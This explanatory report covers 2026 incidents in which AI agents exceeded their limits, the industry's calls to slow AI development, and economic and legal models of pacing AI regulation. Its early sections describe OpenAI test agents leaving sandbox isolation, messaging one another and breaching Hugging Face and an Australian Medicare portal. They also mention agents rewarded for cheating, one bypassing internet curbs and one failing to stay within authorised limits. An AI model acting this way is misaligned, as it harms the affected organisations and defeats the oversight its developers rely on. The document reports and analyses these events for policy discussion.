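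The Omnibus took eight months and SB 53 took twelve, which suggests that legislators can pass a narrow AI law within about a year if they agree on its aim. Most of the remaining delay came from disagreement or from putting the law into practice.

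## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the calls to slow down

Even a year is too long to respond to some of the events of 2026, so it makes sense to measure responses in days and months. In June, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website, and nobody noticed for almost eight weeks. In July, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers, over one weekend.

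### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and use security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks found ways to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and looked for answers on other companies' computers. Between 11 and 13 July they took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems. By METR's count, about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

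Most of the agents already had the answers they needed. They kept going because the test was publicly described as also checking how an answer had been found. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July. Drawing on a conference talk by OpenAI, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging* that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed login credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that its own agents were the attackers. OpenAI admitted this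 publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI could have acted much sooner. Its technical report states that an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, more than six weeks before the attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced the activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents crashed a shared service by overloading it. Engineers closed the weaknesses they had found and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI had the information it needed to prevent the attack, but the managers handling the crash did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

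### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, in an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on health in Australia. When the agent could not get unpublished data from one government agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read public and private files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI and the Australian government said they had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

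OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August while reviewing billions of old training and test runs. It then spent a month "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister during that month and did not mention the breach. On 10 September OpenAI emailed a public mailbox meant for reports of security flaws.

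The government was not especially quick either. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages, reports that staff first read OpenAI's message about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office did not hear until 19 September. Albanese announced the breach four days later.

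| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11 to 13 July | 18 June |
| Who detected it | Hugging Face | OpenAI, in a later review |
| When OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | 20 July | 11 August |
| When OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| When authorities heard | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 10 September, from OpenAI |
| When the public heard | 16 July, and 21 July about OpenAI's role | 23 September |
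| Days from break-in to public knowledge of OpenAI's role | 10 | 97 |
| What followed | Pauses in training, an outside investigation, official inquiries | A task force, a rapid review, plans for a regulator |

OpenAI was unaware of the breach for 54 of the 97 days in the Australian case, then investigated it for 30 days before telling anyone. The government took the other 13. The delay was far shorter in the Hugging Face case, mainly because Hugging Face was monitoring its own systems and published what it found. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without his company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said that OpenAI "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner".

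By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents had done things nobody intended. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during tests. Google admitted in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems without permission in May, and Meta reported an intrusion by a model it was evaluating. None of these incidents is known to have caused serious harm. But the public knows mostly about incidents that companies looked for and chose to report, so the true number could be much larger.

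### What the companies stopped

Only months earlier, Anthropic had weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will use as models become more capable. The policy had committed the company to pausing development if those safeguards were inadequate, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That exception applies in a close race, when companies have the strongest reason to cut corners.

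After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI locked away the internal model mainly responsible and paused some training. Its August pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Pausing this stage was sensible because OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and probing the company's systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) gives the dates.

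| Announced or reported | What the company stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August, OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August, OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| 31 August, Anthropic | External cybersecurity tests and riskier training exercises | Several weeks |
| 25 September, OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it was confident of new safeguards |
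| 28 September, OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date |
| 30 November, Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |
| 30 November, Anthropic | Use of each new leading model for research on better ones | The first 14 days after training |

OpenAI's September pause was broader than its August pause and came after the company had already strengthened its controls. On 20 September, an agent in training got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. A few days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably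 stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Anthropic's delay in November was unusual because no incident forced it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that the company also paused general releases of new leading models. Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Dozens of technical staff moved to safety and related work, and the company planned to move over 100 more, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller research projects continued.

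Outsiders could check very little of this. They can see whether a company has released a product, but not whether a training run has stopped. OpenAI had no embedded assessors until mid-November, so the public had to take its word for the pauses in August and September. OpenAI also decided which models were its "most capable" and when its new safeguards were good enough. METR had extensive access to Anthropic from August to October, but METR's task was to measure how fast Anthropic was progressing, not to enforce a pause.

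### Calls for restraint

Some of the pressure to slow down came from inside the industry. In July, AI company employees called for a slower pace in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Two months later, Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly, and he used the letter's title for his own plan.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults might take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense because researchers could not have learned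 much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones available then. He considered current models good subjects for study, so he thought an extra year or two would now be useful.

His plan had three steps:

1. Every leading AI company would let a team of outside evaluators work inside it, with access similar to an employee's. They would check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Some banks already have resident government supervisors.
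2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need help from governments, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, while guarding against secret violations.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei did not propose a halt, and he supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. He also wanted companies to start setting standards together before legislation because, as he is quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, "passing laws can take time".

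Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow. Companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about the danger that had prompted the essay, because the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release.

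Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026) reports that he cited Meta's delay of a model as an example of caution. Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI companies train on and would lose business if they trained less. Nvidia later signed the White House accord, which called for better oversight but not a slower pace.

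President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentary in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Both governments were treating AI as a race, which made the third step of the plan seem unlikely.

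Other critics thought Amodei's plan came from the wrong person or was too weak. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition made AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought the driver should stop, while Amodei was only proposing to slow down.

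Häggström was even less impressed when Amodei gave figures for the slowdown. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei recommended a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic would begin with 14 days. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) considers a case in which six more generations of models lead to a critical level of ability. The waits would total 12 weeks at 14 days each, compared with 12 to 18 months under Amodei's recommendation. The delay would probably be shorter in both cases, since people and older models could continue the research during the waits. Even so, a short wait would give researchers some time to examine a new model before relying on it to build another.

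### What governments did

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor or evaluator. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reposted CNBC report, quotes him praising the executives' "tremendous self-policing". The accord came 70 days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack on Hugging Face. That is fast for an agreement between rivals, and it was possible partly because the accord required so little of them.

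The day after the signing, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer protection law, confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. According to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026), the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Unlike the accord, the inquiry does not depend on the companies' goodwill, but it had produced no public findings by early December. US Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate investigation into the attack in September.

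The United States and China made some progress despite their rivalry. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could stop one government from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack by the other. It would not limit what either country builds. A government can also use it only for incidents it knows about, and Australia did not know for 84 days that OpenAI's agent had entered its systems.

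Australia has gone furthest towards new binding rules. On 10 November, about two months after OpenAI's email, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties after Medicare* reports that the government plans a regulator that can test models and impose penalties. The government will also consider making it a crime for a company to fail to prevent its AI from doing harm. The review recommended a deadline for reporting incidents, with some protection from penalties for companies that report promptly. This protection would encourage honesty. The government had not decided how long companies would have to report.

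OpenAI is unlikely to be punished for the Medicare breach. HeadTopics reports that the agent apparently broke no Australian law, and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The breach exposed a gap in the law, though courts can handle many other cases involving new technology with old rules. In September, ministers hoped to introduce a bill by the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. By late November, Information Age reported that the bill was due to be introduced in 2027.

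### Embedded evaluators in practice

By early December, outside evaluators were working with Anthropic and OpenAI, but on terms largely set by the companies. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, already a business partner, as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued in a published letter that evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they evaluate.

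METR is more independent. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security specialist Jacob Krell objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Krell preferred this access to none, but thought the public should treat it as a pilot. Access also doesn't guarantee that the public sees the results. Anthropic redacted some of the key findings behind METR's November report.

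OpenAI had more trouble getting started. In October it dismissed three employees for breaking rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders, a serious problem for evaluators who depend on honest conversations with staff.

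On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. A team of six from Apollo would spend four months examining whether models might secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

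These protections are useful, but as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the agreements fall short of what Altman promised in September. Assessors see the material they need for particular questions but lack an employee's general access. Four months is also much shorter than the ongoing presence Amodei had described. An evaluator with a narrow question might never have found the May messages between agents, which appeared in ordinary training runs before anyone knew they mattered.

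### Whether voluntary restraint worked

The companies took real steps to restrain themselves. OpenAI gave up a planned release and stopped work on its best models even though its rivals could continue. Its email to Australia was late and went to the wrong place, but the company reported a breach that nobody else had found. The company also said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search old records for other incidents, Information Age reported. Outside assessors were working with OpenAI about two months after Altman's pledge, much faster than Congress has moved on any of its AI bills.

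But most of the restraint came after something had gone wrong. OpenAI did not stop its tests in late May or June, when doing so would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Its two-week pause in August did not prevent another escape from a training environment in September. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace. Its six-week delay in November is better evidence of foresight. METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled, and at that pace six weeks covers progress that used to take about three months. Some of that progress will still happen, because smaller-scale research continued.

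The influence of commercial interests on these decisions is less clear. A slower pace across the industry would help the leading companies keep their lead, and a reputation for caution helps when selling shares. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay, though many other things could explain that. But every month without a new model gives customers a reason to go elsewhere. Amodei hopes that safer practices will spread as companies compete for staff and customers. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's leading position also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence. Both effects are plausible, and the events of 2026 do not show which is stronger.

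Relying on voluntary restraint is risky even when companies act in good faith, because a company can promise to pause and later decide that it can't, as Anthropic did in February. OpenAI's promise in September could end whenever the company judged its safeguards adequate, and nobody outside had the authority to overrule that judgment. Embedded evaluators may make such promises easier to check, but they cannot enforce them, and a company that dislikes their questions can decline to renew the arrangement.

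Amodei's warning in September implies that the time to act could run out between March and September 2027. He may be wrong about the danger or the date, but on his estimate even Australia's law, one of the fastest planned responses, would take effect with a few months to spare at best. The law would also give Australian authorities no direct power to stop a training run in California.

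## Slowing the technology or speeding up the institutions

By Amodei's estimate, Australia's planned law would arrive with only a few months to spare. To widen that margin, governments could slow AI down or make rules faster. But slowing AI down also prolongs any danger that already exists, so economists have tried to work out when a delay reduces the total risk.

### When delay reduces danger

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes "state risks" from "step risks". Some later writers call both "hazards". A state risk builds up for as long as a capability exists. For example, every month that nuclear missiles stand ready to launch is another month in which a false alarm could start a war. A step risk comes from advancing to a stronger capability, such as training an AI model whose behaviour nobody can yet predict. A slower pace exposes people to state risks for longer and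 does not by itself make any step safer.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) adds these dangers together using a hazard rate, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12. The probability of a catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because a catastrophe that happens in March cannot happen again in June.

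Suppose AI has to pass through four more steps before the danger ends. Each step adds 0.05 to the cumulative hazard, and each month along the way adds 0.01. At three months a step, the total is 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.32, a 27 percent chance of catastrophe. At six months a step, it is 0.20 + 0.24 = 0.44, or 36 percent, so the delay raises the risk. But if people use the extra time to halve all the hazards, the total falls to 0.22, or 20 percent. The delay leaves the risk unchanged if people use it to reduce the hazards by about 27 percent.

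In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that faster growth usually lowers total existential risk. It may raise the danger in a particular year, but people spend fewer years at each dangerous level of technology. They also become richer sooner and so more willing to pay for safety, as in Aschenbrenner's 2020 model.

This argument depends on the danger eventually falling as technology advances, and on governments responding to the danger reasonably well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result. The argument could also fail if haste makes each step much more dangerous, as people who worry about the pacing problem expect. A company that trains a new model every two months has less time to test each one than a company that waits six months.

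### Learning before committing

Waiting can also help because it gives people time to learn more about a technology. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can adopt a new technology that may turn out to be dangerous. Society gradually learns how likely a disaster is. If one happens, some industries may be unable to go back to the old technology, so the damage continues.

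Acemoglu and Lensman found that a technology that is improving faster should be adopted later, even though it offers more, if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. An industry that adopts it today may also be committing itself to more powerful and more harmful versions later, so it is worth waiting longer for better evidence. Adoption should start slowly and speed up as time passes without bad news.

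This conclusion is compatible with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, because their model concerns how quickly to develop a technology, while Acemoglu and Lensman's concerns how widely to use it. But Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a technology does no harm until somebody adopts it, and that evidence arrives even if nobody adopts it. AI fits neither assumption well. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and years of evidence about old models may reveal little about new ones.

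In the model in *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), people learn about a technology both by waiting and by using it on a larger scale. A company may know more than the regulator, and it may gain more than society if things go well or suffer less if they go badly. Its advances are irreversible. The best policy in this model is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may develop or deploy the technology at each date. The regulator adjusts the cap as its own evidence changes, and the company faces no penalty below the cap.

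"Best" here means that no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows. If a company that is keen to go ahead slows down voluntarily, it has probably learned something worrying, and society benefits from its caution. Its wish to exceed the cap is much weaker evidence that going faster is safe, because it would prefer a faster pace than society would even if both knew the same facts.

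A tax gives weaker protection than a hard limit. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) describe a company that pays a steady tax on its research and grows slightly more confident whenever no disaster happens. It may always be just confident enough to continue, although society would prefer it to stop. When disasters are rare but enormous, their absence so far is poor evidence of safety. A hard limit stops the company however confident it is.

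In the later paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, of the policies with this guarantee, only an adaptive speed limit would never give a regulator reason to abandon it halfway. That is useful, given how easily Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The result still holds if the extra time allows people to write laws or do safety research. But the proof assumes that a regulator can measure how far a technology has advanced and enforce the cap, and the European Commission has struggled to keep even one computing threshold up to date.

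### What waiting costs

If powerful AI would save lives, some people will die because of a delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone now alive will eventually die without it. In his simplest calculation, people have about 40 years left on average but would live for about 1,400 if superintelligence ended ageing and disease. Building it would therefore raise their life expectancy even if it had a 97 percent chance of killing everyone, since 3 percent of 1,400 years is 42 years.

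Even if building superintelligence is a better gamble than never building it, people may get better odds by waiting. About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent today, a one-year delay only has to reduce it to about 19.4 percent to improve the average person's chance of living to benefit. For someone with a 10 percent chance of dying within the year, the risk would have to fall to about 11 percent. The old and the ill therefore have much more to lose from a delay than the young.

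Bostrom's fuller models also include progress in safety, quality of life and people's preference for earlier benefits. In many of them, the best course is to develop AI quickly until it is nearly ready, then pause briefly before putting it to full use. He warns that a badly planned pause could backfire, for instance if companies build up unused computing power and then advance suddenly.

His calculation leaves out people not yet born, although Parfit and Ord considered their loss the worst part of extinction. The 1,400-year figure also depends on medicine stopping ageing within the lifetimes of people alive today, and clinical trials could delay that. Giving weight to future people, or expecting a smaller gain in lifespan, would justify a longer wait.

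### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

Amodei hopes an extra year or two would give safety researchers time to learn how to control powerful models. Gan asks whether a government could promise to limit both the danger and the delay. In his scenario, AI advancing at full speed takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually all mental work. Companies divide their computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer.

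In this model, the monthly hazard is the sum of the state hazard and the step hazard, multiplied by e^(−S), where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the monthly hazard. The government promises to keep the combined hazard from three companies below about 0.049 a month. It also promises that no stage of progress will arrive more than 12 months late, because a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up.

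Without safety research, the final AI's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. If all the computing power went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the whole task would take about 17 months. The promises allow 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of delay. No rule can therefore satisfy both promises unless safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes.

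Companies also have to develop the AI during those 30 months. Gan proposes that they do nothing but safety research for the first year, then repeat the original 18-month path. Computing power quadruples during that year, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half. Safety research can use the rest. He compares this plan with cheaper versions:

| Policy | Productivity of safety research needed to keep both promises | Chance of catastrophe | Customer services lost over five years |
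|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling at the assumed level | 75 percent | None |
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing power on safety | 69 percent of the assumed level | 8 percent at that productivity, 2 percent at the assumed level | 13 percent |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40 percent of computing power on safety | The assumed level | 8 percent | 4.1 percent |
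| A year of safety research, then the usual 5 percent on safety | 108 percent of the assumed level | 9 percent at the assumed level, though the ceiling fails | 4.7 percent |

The loss over five years would be 13 percent, but customers would get no service at all for the first 30 months. Companies with shareholders are very unlikely to accept that voluntarily.

The chances of catastrophe are forecasters' judgements, not measurements. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, supplied the 75 percent risk, the 18 months and the rival's year. Gan cites much lower estimates from others, including one forecasting group's estimate of a 25 percent chance of an AI takeover by 2100.

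The productivity of safety research is even less certain. The AI Futures Project thought that strict oversight would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent, and Gan derived an estimate of productivity from this by assuming that such oversight was equivalent to a one-year pause. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, so a government could not tell whether productivity was half the assumed level, which would make its promises impossible to keep, or high enough to make them easy to keep.

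The plan also relies on early safety research still protecting later models. If half of the knowledge from that research loses its value as AI advances, safety research would have to be more productive than the scenario assumes. A later pause may then be better, especially if stronger models make safety research more productive. In one version of the scenario, a year-long pause reduces the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points if it begins after about nine months, and by 44.8 if it begins immediately. This supports Bostrom's preference for a late pause only under those conditions.

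A delay can even be harmful. If safety research achieved nothing, giving capability research less computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because AI would spend longer at each dangerous level. A complete pause at the start would instead lower it by 4.7 points, because computing power would keep growing during the pause and companies would later pass through the most dangerous levels more quickly. Gan warns that this advantage could disappear if the faster pace makes each step more dangerous.

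A low monthly ceiling can also allow a high total risk. If the hazard stayed at 0.049 a month for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 77 percent, no better than at full speed. The risks in the table are much lower because the hazard is usually well below the ceiling. A government that wanted to limit the total risk would have to set a limit for the whole period.

### Rules that can change quickly

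Lawyers who study the pacing problem have mostly looked for ways to make rules more quickly. Gary Marchant has long recommended soft law, meaning standards, codes of conduct and guidelines that courts cannot directly enforce. Experts can write them within months, apply them across borders and revise them without a vote in a legislature. Funders, insurers and customers can give them force by refusing to deal with anyone who ignores them, as the NIH did with its rules on recombinant DNA. But soft law is weak against someone like He Jiankui, who could work without his profession's approval.

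Soft law is stronger when a binding law backs it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that follow it can more easily show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign the code but still had to obey the Act.

A regulatory sandbox lets companies try a new product under supervision before all the usual rules apply. By 2020, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had adopted some form of sandbox for financial technology, and the EU AI Act requires member states to provide them for AI. Koh and Sanguanmoo support sandboxes in their 2024 paper, provided that the boundary is hard and regulators move it only when their own evidence changes. A regulator therefore needs enough experts to understand the evidence. Sandboxes also suit products that supervisors can contain, and an AI agent might act outside the sandbox.

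An expiry date, like the one in Obernolte and Trahan's draft, makes legislators review a law. Congress put one on several surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, renewed them repeatedly, and let some lapse in 2020 when it could not agree on another renewal. A safety rule can lapse the same way, as New START did, so expiry dates are better suited to rules that may become harmful with age.

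A default rule sets in advance what happens if officials do nothing. In 1984, frustrated by slow regulation of hazardous waste, Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency until May 1990 to finish setting treatment standards. After that date, the law would ban any waste that still lacked a standard from landfills. This gave industry, which often benefits from delay, a strong reason to want the rules finished, and the agency issued the last of them in May 1990.

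A similar default could have helped with the AI Act's computing threshold. If the Commission had not revised it by a fixed date, the strictest duties could have extended automatically to any model as capable as those the threshold originally covered. Like the regular reviews under the Montreal Protocol, this would have spared supporters a new political fight over whether to act. But legislators can always postpone a default they find too burdensome, just as European lawmakers postponed the deadline for the high-risk AI rules six days before it arrived.

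Some delays are due to a lack of staff. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to targets for review speed. Approval times for new drugs roughly halved within a decade. Critics object that the agency now depends on money from the companies it oversees.

### Licensing AI like aircraft

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (June 2026) argued that AI could go from a toy to a "country of geniuses" in the several years Congress can take to act. Anthropic had previously focused on transparency laws such as SB 53, because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take. Amodei now considered the evidence strong enough for binding rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration. The most advanced models would have to pass tests and audits, and the government could block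 or reverse the release of an unsafe one.

An aircraft maker has to show the FAA that a new design meets safety standards before airlines can carry passengers in it. If AI companies needed similar permission, a slow regulator would delay the technology instead of falling behind it. But a rule that applied only at release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face a month after Amodei's essay, since OpenAI was still testing the agents involved. Licensing would also have to cover what companies do with models internally.

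Aviation regulators can also rely on well-established tests. Engineers know how to measure the load a wing can bear, but AI researchers do not yet agree on what would prove a model safe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposal, published eight days before Amodei's, for leaving safety testing vague. OpenAI described how federal law would override state law in much more detail than how anyone would measure danger or who would do the assessments.

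Amodei is wary of detailed requirements. He writes that when a company follows a fixed list, unimportant items can easily take up 95 percent of the work, while some of the greatest dangers are not on the list. Anthropic has had this problem with its own safety policy, which is far easier for it to rewrite than a law is for Congress.

The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, before the FAA grounded the rest. An AI regulator with few specialists of its own would probably depend even more on the companies it regulates.

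Some critics think Anthropic actually wants regulatory capture. David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, claims the company uses fear to promote rules that only it can easily meet, shutting out start-ups and open models. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks compared the proposed agency to the offices where Americans get their driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval while China went ahead.

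Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt less capable models, or companies with low revenue or low spending on training. Kahn mostly agrees, pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that China is already stricter than the United States about labelling AI-generated content.

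The exemptions would spare small companies the cost of the rules. They would help less with a company about to catch up with the leaders, which would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor. The comparison with restaurants is also imperfect, because many people can afford to open a restaurant but very few companies can afford to train a leading model. Exemptions also don't stop a regulator from relying on the companies' own experts, as the FAA did with Boeing, and public money for independent testers would do more to prevent that.

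### Whether AI can help governments act faster

Amodei worries that regulators will be too slow to approve medicines that AI helps invent. A drug typically spends seven or eight years in the regulatory process in the United States or Europe. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence they would need to accept new methods, such as using AI to predict whether a drug is toxic or to simulate part of a trial's control group. They could then adopt a method as soon as it proved reliable. Officials would still need results from real patients to check the predictions.

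AI might also speed up ordinary rulemaking. Officials could use it to sort thousands of public comments, compare a draft with existing law or search companies' reports for similar incidents. AI would do less to resolve disagreement, which caused much of the American delay over AI. Companies could also use it to write longer objections and prepare more lawsuits, so an agency might spend the time it saved responding to them.

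In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue that AI would damage the institutions it was supposed to help. They use "institutions" to mean the shared norms and practices of fields such as law, medicine and journalism. In their view, AI erodes expertise, cuts decision-making short and isolates people from one another. An office that gives its routine work to AI may stop training the junior staff who would have become its experts. Employees who consult a machine instead of their colleagues get less practice at settling disagreements.

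The argument about short-circuited decisions bears most directly on speed. If an insurer uses AI to reject a medical bill, the patient may learn that the treatment will cost more but not whether there was a good reason. Slow procedures take time partly because people are explaining a decision, objecting to it and changing their minds. If AI removed those steps, a government could act faster but would find it harder to notice its mistakes.

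Hartzog and Silbey cite the case of some 30,000 Dutch parents whom the authorities wrongly accused of welfare fraud with the help of an automated system. The harm was severe, and the parents had little way to challenge the accusations. But journalists and members of parliament eventually exposed the scandal, and the Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021. The case shows that automation can make an agency unjust, but it does not support the claim that AI is "a death sentence for civic institutions".

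In a summary reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they ought to work, when many real ones are already failing people. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer may have to choose between imperfect advice from AI and no advice at all. In his review of both papers for Jotwell, Paul Horwitz argues that respect for institutions and their rules was declining well before AI, and that AI may only be speeding up the decline.

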